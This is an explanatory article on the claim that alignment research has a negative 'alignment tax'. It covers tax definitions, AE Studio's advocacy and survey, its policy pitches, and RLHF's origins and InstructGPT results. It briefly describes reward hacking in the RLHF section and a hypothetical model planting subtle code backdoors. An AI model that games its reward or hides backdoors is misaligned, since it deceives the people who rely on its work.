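# Claims that alignment research pays for itself in AI capability

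## What does it mean to say that alignment research pays for itself?

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, even when nobody is checking. People have usually counted it as a cost, since a company that spends money and researchers on alignment has less of each for making its systems more powerful. Some advocates of AI safety argue that alignment work also makes AI more useful, so whoever funds it gets the money back in better AI. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that safety researchers helped develop and that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

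Capability is what a system can do when someone uses it well, whether or not anybody wants the result. A program that can find security holes in banking software has the same capability whether the bank or a thief uses it. Alignment concerns what the system does with its abilities.

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, starts out as a base model, trained only to predict how a text continues. This training teaches it a lot of grammar, facts and programming, but it does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, as if the text were an exam paper. Post-training, which is everything the developer does to the model after that, turns it into an assistant. Usually the model first learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). It then goes through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare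 answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind that people would probably prefer.

### The alignment tax

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra cost of making sure that a system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. This usual definition comes from *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum by markovial and others. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. The cost may be developers' time, extra computing or worse performance rather than money. The Forum entry's scale runs from "No Tax", where alignment doesn't reduce performance and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to "Max Tax", where aligning the system destroys all of its performance. Christiano saw two ways to deal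 with a tax between these extremes: find developers willing to pay it, or do research that lowers it.

That scale stops at zero. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, proposed extending it below zero in *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024). A system has a negative alignment tax if it performs better because of its alignment.

One way to measure the tax is to subtract test scores. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as

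Δ_tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests, θ_pre is the model before safety training and θ_safe is the model after it. A model that falls from 70 to 67 has paid a tax of 3 points. One that rises from 70 to 74 has paid a tax of −4. For a real case, take *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of shaping a model's behaviour through the text in its initial training. Average benchmark scores came out 2 to 4 percentage points lower. Tests of factual knowledge and of following instructions barely moved, while some reasoning tests got worse. Even this modest figure is hard to read as the price of alignment. The researchers had started from a mix of training text that its makers had tuned on several of the same benchmarks, and adding almost any other text might have cost a few points.

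The other common measure is a ratio of costs. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, define the tax as the marginal cost of deploying an aligned system over an equivalent unaligned one. If the unaligned system costs 100 and the aligned one 110, the tax is 10%. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, uses a similar ratio, safety spending divided by capability spending, and adds that it can change as a technology grows more powerful. For example, fire-resistant materials more or less solve the problem of burning buildings, even for much larger buildings, while computer security needs continual work because advances in computing keep giving attackers new openings. Cotton-Barratt guesses that the tax on AI will peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. If so, a low tax on chatbots is poor evidence about the tax on those later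 systems, which is the one that matters most.

Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI at the time, divided alignment taxes into three types in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). Much of the later discussion uses these categories.

A performance tax means that the aligned model does worse at some task than the unaligned version. Leike suggests measuring the loss by how much more computing the aligned model needs at the time of use to get back to the old score. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, it needs twice as much, which is a 100% tax. If it needs four answers on one task in ten, and one answer on each of the other nine, the total is 4 × 10% + 1 × 90% = 130% of the original computing, so the tax is 30%. Leike mistakenly puts it at 40%, as a reader pointed out under *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*, a linkpost on LessWrong.

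A development tax is what a developer spends on aligning a model, including researchers, computing, and pay for the people who compare answers. Leike roughly guessed that OpenAI's use of RLHF to turn its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Most of this cost does not depend on the size of the model, though Leike expected companies to put larger teams on larger models anyway.

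A time-to-deployment tax is a delay in releasing a model. Post-training GPT-3 took OpenAI about nine months. By the time of Leike's essay, the company could reuse enough data and code to get a fairly good model in three. Leike did not expect this shorter time to last, because at some point models would do work that people struggle to judge, and the existing methods would no longer be enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an economic analysis of the race to build human-level AI, describes the whole alignment tax in roughly this way, as extra computing and time that slow the developer down.

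These costs can have different signs in the same project. Leike judged that RLHF's effect on usability was a strongly negative tax for most purposes, since base models "aren't trying to help you", but OpenAI still had to pay the researchers and wait the nine months. Taken literally, then, "pays for itself" means that the gain in performance is worth more than the money and the delay. A commenter under AE Studio's post pointed out that even then, the money a company spends on alignment is still a tax if the company knows a cheaper way to get more capability. AE Studio answered that some alignment techniques might be the cheapest way to get certain capabilities, and that this is the reason to look for them.

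How much a given tax matters also depends on what the AI system is used for. Leike thought that even 10% could be prohibitive for a company selling access to a language model, because customers can switch easily. A company could tolerate a much higher tax on a system that does alignment research internally. If that research would otherwise cost 1% of the budget for the next model, a tax of 1,000% would raise it to only 11%.

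### Three claims under one slogan

At least three claims go under the heading of alignment paying for itself, and the evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The improvement claim is that applying an alignment technique to a model makes it better at its work. Anyone who has the model with and without the technique can test this. The adoption claim is that safety researchers invent methods that other developers then adopt for profit, whether or not they care about safety. Testing it requires finding out who invented a method, who adopted it and why. The parity claim is that safe advanced AI is no harder to build than unsafe advanced AI. Of the three, this claim matters most to someone who funds alignment to prevent a catastrophe, and it is by far the hardest to test, because nobody has built both of the systems it compares.

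The first two claims are easily mistaken for evidence of parity. In *Alignment can be the "clean energy" of AI* (2025), for instance, AE Studio moves from the fact that the leading companies use RLHF to the prospect that aligned AI in general could become the competitive choice. That may happen, but the widespread use of RLHF does not establish that it will.

A commenter on AE Studio's 2024 post wrote that people use "alignment tax" for several different quantities. Thing 1 is the difference in difficulty between building the nearest friendly transformative AI and the nearest dangerous one, where "transformative" means powerful enough to remake society. Thing 2 is the expected difference in difficulty between building the transformative AI that people are likely to build if it has to be friendly and building it if it can be either friendly or dangerous. Thing 3 is the average amount by which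 effort spent on alignment reduces the usefulness of AI in general. Thing 3 can be negative while Things 1 and 2 are positive, in which case alignment work makes AI more useful on the whole but friendly AI is still harder to build. The commenter thought AE Studio was "way too hasty" in treating this as good news.

Suppose, for example, that a safe system costs 130 to build and an unsafe one costs 100. Alignment researchers then discover a technique that makes any system cheaper to train and cuts both costs by 20. The improvement claim is true of this technique, and so is the adoption claim, because every developer will want to save 20. But the safe system now costs 110 and the unsafe one costs 80. The gap is still 30, which is now 37.5% of the unsafe system's cost, up from 30%.

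| | Safe system | Unsafe system | Gap | Gap as share of unsafe cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the research | 130 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 20 off both | 110 | 80 | 30 | 37.5% |
| 25 off safe, 20 off unsafe | 105 | 80 | 25 | 31.25% |
| 35 off safe only | 95 | 100 | −5 | −5% |

A developer with a budget of 90 could afford neither system before the research and can now afford only the unsafe one. In the third row, the two measures of the tax disagree. The research helps the safe system slightly more than the unsafe one, which narrows the gap in money but widens it in proportion. The safe system is cheaper only in the last row, where the technique doesn't help anyone building the unsafe system.

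That last row is close to what AE Studio had in mind. In its reply, AE Studio granted that making AI better through alignment research does not by itself make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI. It wanted techniques that improve both alignment and capability so much that a developer who cared only about capability would choose them over methods with similar capability gains but no alignment benefit. AE Studio conceded in the same post "the current practical absence of robust 'negative alignment tax' techniques", so it was mostly describing what it hoped future research would produce.

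Jensen and colleagues give the parity question a mathematical form. In their model of competing developers, the safety of a system is

s = A · X^α · p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, X is the computing spent on safety, p is the system's performance, and A and α describe how productive safety spending is. The exponent θ determines the size of the tax. If θ is 0.5, doubling performance while safety spending stays constant cuts the odds of safety by about 29%. If θ is below zero, better performance makes the system safer, so there is no tax.

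Performance in the model also grows with computing, as a power β of the amount spent on it. A developer can therefore keep the ratio of safety to capability spending constant and still see the odds of safety fall. If both budgets double, s changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, that factor is 0.84, so the odds of safety fall by 16%. Jensen and colleagues assumed these formulas, and they say that there is far less research on how safety scales with computing than on how performance does. The model doesn't provide a value of θ for AI, but it does show what would have to be true for advocates of parity to be right.

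Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ might be low or negative in markets where buyers think only safe products perform well. Few people will buy an unsafe self-driving car, for example. But they add that even here a tax can return once the car exists. An owner or maker who lets the car drive itself on city streets as well as on highways gets more use out of it, but has to pay more for the same level of safety. Buyers must also be able to recognise an unsafe product, which they can probably do with a car that swerves but less easily with an AI system that behaves well as long as someone is watching.

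### Is the claim true by definition?

A different complaint is that the argument wins through its choice of words. Much depends here on what "aligned" means.

Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) gives the narrow definition, under which an AI system is aligned with a person H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes H likes them, when H prefers oranges. The assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned, because it was trying to do what H wanted. Teaching it more about H's tastes would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Because the definition separates alignment from capability, it gives the improvement claim some content, namely that a change in what the model is trying to do has made it perform better.

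Nobody can easily observe what a model is trying to do. Christiano calls the definition "extremely imprecise" because it is unclear how words such as "motive" apply to an AI system. In practice people look at behaviour, and often at whether users get what they asked for, so alignment judged this way is very close to usefulness.

AE Studio offers GPT-4 as evidence, saying that post-training made it both far more useful and far more aligned than its base model. Another commenter objected that "useful" and "aligned" measure similar things here, because a system that ignores instructions is neither. If "aligned" means "does what users ask", AE Studio's observation is that a model which does more of what users ask is more useful to them, which would be true whatever the experiment had shown. The commenter also described what a real alignment tax would look like. The base model would be reluctant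 to work but would occasionally produce professional-looking code with a subtle, deliberate backdoor, while the model after RLHF would reliably produce clumsy code with no backdoor. Someone would then have to choose between skill and trustworthiness.

Part of the disagreement is over the baseline. Post-training teaches a model to respond to requests, which makes it more useful and arguably more dangerous. It also teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, which makes it safer and perhaps slightly less useful. Suppose a base model scores 50 for usefulness, a version trained only to be helpful scores 72, and a version trained both to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests scores 70. The alignment tax is −20 compared with the base model and 2 compared with the helpful-only version. Both figures are correct, but the second isolates the effect of the refusals on usefulness. The experiments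 of Sun and colleagues are closer to the second comparison. Their formula starts from a pre-trained model, but they tested versions of Qwen and Llama that had already learned to follow instructions, and found that ordinary safety training can reduce general ability.

The commenter who pressed the definitional point hardest reached a similar conclusion about RLHF. People who compare answers tend to reward helpfulness and decency together because no one has told them to separate the two. The commenter doubted that capability would suffer if they were told to reward helpfulness alone, and thought it might well improve. The commenter made the same point about their own technique, in which an AI agent thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it. A developer can have the agent check whether the action will work, what it will cost, whether it is ethical, or all of these. Adding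 the ethical check takes slightly longer, so the alignment tax is small but above zero. The commenter thought such techniques were useful for both alignment and capability, but that the tax still could not go below zero.

Suppose the alignment tax is the cost of the cheapest aligned system minus the cost of the cheapest system of any kind. This tax cannot be negative, because systems of any kind include aligned ones. The difference can be negative only if the aligned system is compared with an unaligned one, as in the last row of the table above. In that case, a developer free to build anything would choose the aligned system at 95 and pay no tax.

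AE Studio accepted part of this. It distinguishes techniques that developers can turn to either purpose, like the agent that thinks ahead, from techniques that inherently improve both alignment and capability. It puts RLHF in the second class, citing its use by all the major companies, including some that "seem to hardly care about alignment per se". It argues that refusals are a small part of what RLHF does, since RLHF accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4 and its base model. AE Studio thinks it fair to call the tax negative when a method invented for safety becomes so useful that even "greedy capitalists" cannot compete without it.

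This partly answers the charge of wordplay, because what companies will pay for is a matter of fact that no definition of "aligned" can guarantee. But the evidence supports the adoption claim and leaves open whether safety comes with the usefulness. If developers can reward helpfulness alone and keep the commercial benefit, RLHF belongs with the techniques that serve either purpose. To belong in AE Studio's stronger class, a technique would have to be useful and safe because of the same feature, so that a developer who removed the safety would also lose the usefulness.

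Some people would drop the sorting altogether. According to *Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, RLHF is both an alignment technique and a capability technique, and so, to some degree, is most prosaic alignment work, meaning research that uses current machine-learning methods and models. Each such technique brings powerful AI somewhat closer and somewhat improves the chance that it turns out well. On this view, we should ask how much a technique does of each.

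## Who makes the claim, and how do they argue it?

OpenAI was making a version of this argument by January 2022, ten months before it released ChatGPT. It had used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which it made the default for customers who paid to build its models into their own software. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022) described this as the first use of the company's alignment research in a product. InstructGPT followed instructions much better than GPT-3, made up facts less often and was slightly less toxic. OpenAI already had an alignment problem with the only product it sold, as Fortune (2022) pointed out, so its alignment research was also a way to fix that product.

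Later advocates built on the economic reasoning in the same announcement. Training GPT-3 only on customers' tasks had made it worse at some academic tests, and OpenAI changed its method to shrink this alignment tax because developers are less likely to adopt alignment techniques that "make models worse on tasks that people care about". OpenAI also warned that a model that follows instructions better may be easier to misuse, because some instructions will be harmful.

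In August 2022, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu made the commercial case for alignment more directly in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*. Fine-tuning InstructGPT had taken less than 2% of the computing used for GPT-3's initial training, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback, and customers on average preferred the result. The researchers hoped this would lead other companies to invest more in alignment and users to expect safer models. Paying customers' requests also helped the research by showing how well the techniques worked on a wide range of real tasks.

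But they did not expect RLHF to be enough to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. People could easily check InstructGPT's work on most customer tasks, and the model was not smarter than the people checking. Some customers also found it less creative than the base model.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic wrote in a 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant that "our alignment interventions actually enhance the capabilities of large models". AE Studio quotes the passage in *The case for a negative alignment tax*. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, became less capable, a loss known as an alignment tax. The researchers were not surprised that larger models avoided this loss, because larger models can learn many skills without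 losing the ones they have. They considered aligned behavior "just another capability".

Both companies were describing models that they had already trained. AE Studio drew a much larger conclusion from the same evidence.

### AE Studio's argument

AE Studio, whose chief executive is Judd Rosenblatt, has made this case more persistently than anyone else. In its September 2024 post, *The case for a negative alignment tax*, it argues that commercial pressure towards more powerful AI is so strong that a safety plan which ignores it is unrealistic. A safety technique with no alignment tax does developers no harm, but they have a commercial reason to adopt a technique only if it also improves performance.

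AE Studio would therefore rather discover a technique that makes AI both safer and more capable than one that only makes it safer. Anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast would probably prefer the second.

Put together from AE Studio's various posts, the argument goes like this:

1. Developers will go on building more powerful AI, whatever safety advocates say.
2. Developers adopt techniques that improve their products and avoid techniques that make them worse.
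3. Some alignment techniques improve products. RLHF is the clearest case.
4. More such techniques, and better ones, are probably waiting to be found.
5. So governments, philanthropists and companies should pay for a wide search.

The claim about what developers adopt is the easiest to accept. It assumes only that companies act in their commercial interest, and OpenAI said much the same about its own techniques in 2022. It is harder to be sure that developers will not stop, and AE Studio has hedged that claim. In *Alignment can be the "clean energy" of AI*, it agreed with David Sacks, the Trump administration's lead adviser on AI, that halting AI development would be "like ordering the tides to stop". In a footnote to the same sentence, it allowed that a global pause might eventually become plausible.

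The argument depends mostly on the step from RLHF to better techniques that nobody has found yet. AE Studio acknowledges that RLHF is "clearly not a perfect alignment technique" and "probably won't scale", meaning that it will probably stop working on much more powerful systems. It also says that its examples are almost certainly not the best possible ones, and it calls the idea of a negative tax "fairly speculative and optimistic". So its best evidence that an alignment technique can be commercially irresistible is a technique that it does not expect to align the systems it worries about. AE Studio offers RLHF as a proof of concept, which is reasonable as far as adoption goes, though whether RLHF deserves the credit for ChatGPT is a separate historical question.

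AE Studio itself hopes for a different kind of technique. It suspects that human brains run "prosocial algorithms" that make people consider one another's interests, and that an AI system built similarly would work better with people and be less inclined to harm them. On this view, an agent that automatically predicts how its decisions will affect others, and cares about the result, would need no separate safety layer. AE Studio did not present a working system.

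If alignment techniques make products better, companies have their own reasons to fund them, so it isn't obvious why a government should. AE Studio answers that funding goes to a small cluster of familiar research directions, while most of the unusual ones go unfunded because each will probably fail. It wants to back many of them at once, the way DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded long shots.

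This is an ordinary argument for public research funding, but it changes what "pays for itself" means. If a hundred projects cost $1 million each and one works, that success has to be worth more than $100 million for the search to pay for itself. It may well be worth that to the whole industry, but a single company that cannot stop its rivals from copying the technique may never earn the money back.

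### The survey of alignment researchers

AE Studio opened its 2024 post with evidence that alignment researchers were friendlier to capability work than their reputation suggests. The evidence came from its own survey, which *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) had described that May. About 125 alignment researchers took part, almost all of them in response to a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of alignment takes place. AE Studio promised to donate $40 for each eligible response. The respondents' employers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and various small non-profits, and 18% of respondents said they helped lead an alignment organisation.

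Respondents rated a series of statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Two of these concerned capability:

- "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done." About 70% disagreed.
- "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals." About 65% disagreed.

A commenter under the 2024 post objected that both statements were too extreme for the answers to mean much. "Some probability" could be one in a million, and the advance could be trivial. Goals are mutually exclusive only if pursuing one completely rules out the other. A researcher could be very wary of advancing AI capability and still disagree with both statements. The commenter thought few people would agree with them unless they wanted to signal which side they were on.

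The objection is right that the headline percentages don't measure how many researchers would accept a 20% chance of a sizeable boost to capability, which is closer to the choice they face. If anything, it is surprising that around a third of the sample did not disagree with such strong statements.

Another result from the survey is more convincing. Respondents also predicted how the alignment community as a whole would answer, and they expected it to be much more hostile to capability work than it was. The wording was equally extreme in both cases, so it cannot easily explain the gap. Alignment researchers do seem to overestimate how strongly their colleagues oppose capability work.

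But neither result is evidence for a negative alignment tax, because someone can believe that two kinds of work are compatible without believing that one improves the other. Berg and colleagues themselves thought respondents saw capability research moving so fast that alignment work was unlikely to add much to it. If that is what respondents meant, they were relaxed about spillover because they expected little of it, whereas the later argument for a negative tax depends on alignment research contributing a good deal. Roughly two-thirds of the sample also seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development, which AE Studio treats as unrealistic.

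### Taking the argument to Washington

After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, AE Studio described how it had been presenting alignment to Republican lawmakers and their staff. *Making a conservative case for alignment* (2024) connects the negative tax to national strength by arguing that if alignment research makes systems more useful, then "investing in alignment is investing in US tech leadership". AE Studio also predicted that the new government would not tolerate a significant positive tax, so an alignment technique would have to improve performance, or at least not reduce it much, to be politically viable. It asked for substantial federal funding for neglected approaches to alignment, and reported that lawmakers were receptive to an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

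AE Studio discloses in a footnote that it was at first reluctant to lobby for neglected approaches, because that "happens to be exactly what we are doing". It went ahead after others advised it to be more direct. Its stake in these approaches is a good reason to check the examples independently, though it does not make the argument wrong.

Rosenblatt made the same request in *How Trump can make AI safe*, a Las Vegas Review-Journal op-ed published around the time Trump returned to office. Rosenblatt wrote, without giving examples, that the evidence increasingly pointed to the best alignment research improving capability *because* it makes systems safer and more reliable. This is a stronger claim than AE Studio had made to fellow researchers a few months earlier, when it conceded that robust techniques of this kind did not yet exist.

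In February 2025, AE Studio published two versions of one essay, three days apart. *Alignment can be the "clean energy" of AI* appeared on LessWrong, and *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI* (Rosenblatt, 2025) appeared on the company's site. Most of the text is identical, including a list of ten papers given as examples of alignment that improves performance, and the differences reflect each version's intended readers.

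| | Clean-energy version | Military version |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it addresses | The alignment community, on how to reach policymakers | Conservatives, as one of them ("us conservatives") |
| Main comparison | Wind and solar power | The F-16 fighter |
| Example of falling costs | Solar power, from $100 per watt in the 1970s to under $0.30 | Precision guidance, from million-dollar prototypes to affordable systems |
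| Model for incentives | Guaranteed prices for solar electricity | Defence contracts that reward good cybersecurity |
| RLHF in the main text | A "clearly imperfect" alignment technique | An alignment technique |
| Note that such methods are very unlikely to be enough for superintelligence | Included | Left out |
| Note that a global pause may become plausible | Included | Left out |

The military version keeps one caveat, a footnote that mentions RLHF's "serious shortcomings". Its readers had the most influence over federal money, but they got fewer warnings than readers who already knew the technique's limits.

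The two comparisons also support different claims. Wind and solar power were expensive for decades, until research, subsidies and mass production made them cheaper than fossil fuels in many places. AE Studio's example is Georgetown, a conservative city in Texas that switched to renewable electricity in 2015 because the price was lower and steadier. Nobody can keep a solar panel's cheap electricity while removing the environmental benefit, but it may be possible to keep the capability gains from RLHF without the alignment. The solar comparison is less helpful as evidence that alignment research already makes AI more capable, because for most of its history solar power cost much more than the alternatives and governments chose to subsidise it.

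The F-16 came from a group called the Fighter Mafia, who wanted a light, agile aircraft when military leaders preferred heavier ones with more weaponry. Air forces around the world bought it because it won fights. But as Rosenblatt describes them, the designers were trying to improve combat performance all along. Their story shows that an unpopular design can turn out to be better, whereas the argument is about safety features that also happen to improve performance.

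Both versions make the same three requests. First, the government should offer computing credits, grants or preference in contracts to companies that adopt the best alignment methods or openly test new ones, with no penalty for companies that don't. Second, large numbers of AI agents should do alignment research, which AE Studio thinks would be worthwhile even if only about 1% of their output were useful. Third, computing centres on federal land should set aside part of their capacity for "capability-friendly alignment R&D". None of this requires a developer to slow down. The wording of the last request would exclude alignment research that reduces performance, however much it improves safety.

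One reader of the clean-energy version asked whether officials could tell real alignment work from capability work that a company had relabelled to collect the subsidy. In 2024, AE Studio had itself called this relabelling, known as safetywashing, a real concern. The problem is worse for a programme that rewards techniques for improving both alignment and capability. A company can show better performance with a test score, but nobody has an equally good test for whether a future system will be safe, so officials would probably end up paying for better performance.

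Another reader thought that the plan would work only if nobody would soon build an unaligned superintelligence with existing methods, and that AE Studio should have argued for this assumption openly. A defender of the essay did not claim to know whether there was enough time but hoped so, and said that faster progress on alignment was better in any case. The critic would have agreed if the arrival date of advanced AI were fixed, but that date depends partly on what people choose to work on.

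Rosenblatt took the argument to a much larger audience in June 2025 with a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed, "AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control", crediting RLHF with adding trillions of dollars to AI's value. Any such estimate depends on how much of a chatbot's value one assigns to RLHF and how much to the base model.

Since then, national security has moved to the centre of the pitch. AE Studio now calls alignment a "national asset", on the grounds that the armed forces cannot tolerate a model that behaves unpredictably. Its list of articles by and about its team includes "How to Beat China and Make AI Safe" in *The Wall Street Journal*, and pieces in the *New York Post* and the Jewish newspaper *The Forward*. It also advertises that three government procurement marketplaces have cleared its work for possible contracts. eMerge Americas' *Military-Grade AI* announces a conference session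 with officials from DARPA and the US Army on the theme "Trust determines deployment". This changes the commercial argument slightly, because an army may refuse to use a clever but slightly unreliable system that a company might buy, in which case reliability decides whether there is a sale.

AE Studio first used RLHF as proof that alignment could sell. The company now also lists it among the methods that shape how a model behaves but "don't align the model underneath". It argues that as models keep learning after release, the only alignment that survives will be the kind that also makes them more capable.

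### Advocates outside AE Studio

*Capabilities ∩ alignment research* (∩ means "intersection"), an essay on an MIT Media Lab alumni site, makes the argument mainly to researchers who build more capable AI, and does not ask for public money. It treats capability research as inevitable, or at least hard to slow, and gives them three selfish reasons to take up alignment. The field is less crowded, so there are more new ideas to find. Many of its problems, such as learning from few examples or coping with unfamiliar situations, are central to machine learning anyway. Alignment work can also make it possible to launch a product, and RLHF is again the leading example.

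The essay gives alignment researchers the reverse advice, to keep up with the newest models so that their work might be used in them. Its long list of topics shared by alignment and capability research includes factual accuracy, following instructions and reasoning. Much of this overlap comes from defining alignment broadly enough to include making AI "reliable", so a model that gets fewer facts wrong counts as progress in both.

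A commenter under AE Studio's 2024 post made a more specific proposal, which was to train models on large sets of computer-written text that show human values in action or powerful AI systems obeying people. Companies already want computer-written text to make their models more capable, so the commenter thought it would be easier to persuade selfish developers to accept this approach than most others. AE Studio agreed that such data might have a negative tax. However, the benefit to capability might come from the rest of the text and not from the part about values.

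People can also reassure policymakers without claiming that safety work makes AI more capable. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2%, while the United States starts with about ten times as much computing power as China. The article accepts that these demands would slow the country slightly, but argues that its lead is easily large enough to absorb the loss. The estimate covers safety policy in general, not only alignment techniques, but it addresses the same fear of falling behind.

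The more modest argument is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on undiscovered techniques and holds even if RLHF turns out to be a poor example. But a cost that is trivial for a country may still matter to a company whose customers can quickly switch to a rival. In that case, a law or an agreement would have to make all the companies pay it. AE Studio hopes instead to find techniques that companies would adopt voluntarily.

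## Did alignment research make ChatGPT useful?

Alignment researchers made RLHF practical, building on methods that other people had developed for other reasons, and RLHF made GPT-3 much more helpful. The case for a negative alignment tax relies heavily on a stronger claim, that alignment researchers invented RLHF and that RLHF turned a capable but unhelpful text predictor into ChatGPT. But ChatGPT also had a newer base model than GPT-3, had a chat window and was free, and together these probably explain more of its sudden success than reinforcement learning does.

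### Where RLHF came from

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes to get more of it. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Nobody has a comparable formula for a good summary or a tidy kitchen, though most people recognise one when they see it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method in its title to problems like these, where people know what they want but can't specify it.

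Researchers in robotics and machine learning were training programs with human feedback well before AI safety was an organised field. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) covers several of their systems. In TAMER, by the computer scientists W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, a person watches a program act and rewards it by hand, and a model learns to predict those rewards. Other researchers asked people to compare attempts instead of grading them. Comparisons are easier for people to give than grades, but harder to use in training.

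*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) credited this earlier work. Its algorithm took the same basic approach as one that Riad Akrour and colleagues had published in 2012, and Christiano and colleagues adapted their way of asking for comparisons from another 2012 paper. Their own contribution was to apply the approach at a larger scale. Akrour's group had worked on small tasks with hand-picked features. Christiano and colleagues trained neural networks to control simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and to play Atari games, with no hand-picked features in the games.

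In these experiments, a contractor watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, typically within five seconds. Most of the standard tasks needed between fifteen minutes and five hours of this feedback. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which the researchers had no obvious way to write a reward. People had to judge less than 1% of what the program did.

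The researchers, mostly from OpenAI and DeepMind, gave two reasons for the work that launched modern RLHF. The first was safety. They worried about AI systems whose goals do not match human values, and cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell on that danger. The second was that hard-to-specify goals were holding back reinforcement learning, and they wrote on the paper's first page that a solution could "increase the reach of machine learning more broadly".

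Christiano also regarded RLHF as groundwork for more ambitious schemes, in which AI systems would help people judge work that is too hard for them to check alone. Those schemes all needed a practical way to learn from slow, expensive human judgments, and many researchers doubted that one existed. A first attempt to apply RLHF to language models in 2017 did not look promising enough to pursue. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team at OpenAI, which got RLHF working on language models in 2019. By 2020 the company had used it to train models that wrote good summaries, and some of the team began working on using it in a product.

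### How the method works

The version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT has three stages.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, on answers that people have written to a range of prompts.

In the second stage, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a person ranks them. The developer uses these rankings to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and produces a score, r. The scores have to predict people's choices through this formula:

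P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person will prefer A. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives each player's estimated chance of winning.

Training adjusts the reward model to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For each pair of answers,

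loss = −log P(the answer that the person chose is preferred)

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A, as the scores predicted, and 1.31 if the person chose B. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change it. OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

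In the third stage, the reward model takes the place of the person. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. What the algorithm maximises is not the bare score but

r(x, y) − β · log( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) )

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, π_RL is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π_SFT is the probability that it would have given the same answer after supervised fine-tuning alone. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and β sets its strength. If β is 0.1 and the model has become 20 times as likely to give an answer that scores 2, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or 0.3, and the answer counts for only 1.7.

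The penalty is used because the reward model only approximates human judgment. Without the penalty, the language model can drift towards strange answers that score very well but nobody would want. Scoring well on the training signal without doing what people wanted is called reward hacking.

Nothing in these formulas is specific to safety, because the reward model learns whatever the labelers prefer.

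### What InstructGPT showed

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied these techniques to GPT-3. OpenAI's alignment team hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after testing how well they could spot harmful or sensitive content. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts and the reward model 33,000. The reinforcement-learning stage used 31,000 prompts and needed no further human labels.

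Most of the prompts came from customers trying an earlier version of InstructGPT. Nearly half the prompts asked for open-ended writing, and only about 18% were the classification or question-answering tasks that make up most academic tests. The labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the human preferences were moderately consistent.

The project that advocates cite as an alignment success trained its model mainly for helpfulness. During training, the researchers told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request might be harmful. In the final evaluation, they told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because "this is what we really care about". They left teaching the model to refuse for later work.

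The labelers strongly preferred the result:

| Largest InstructGPT compared with | How often labelers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning only | 73% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a collection of academic tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0, a similar collection | 79% |

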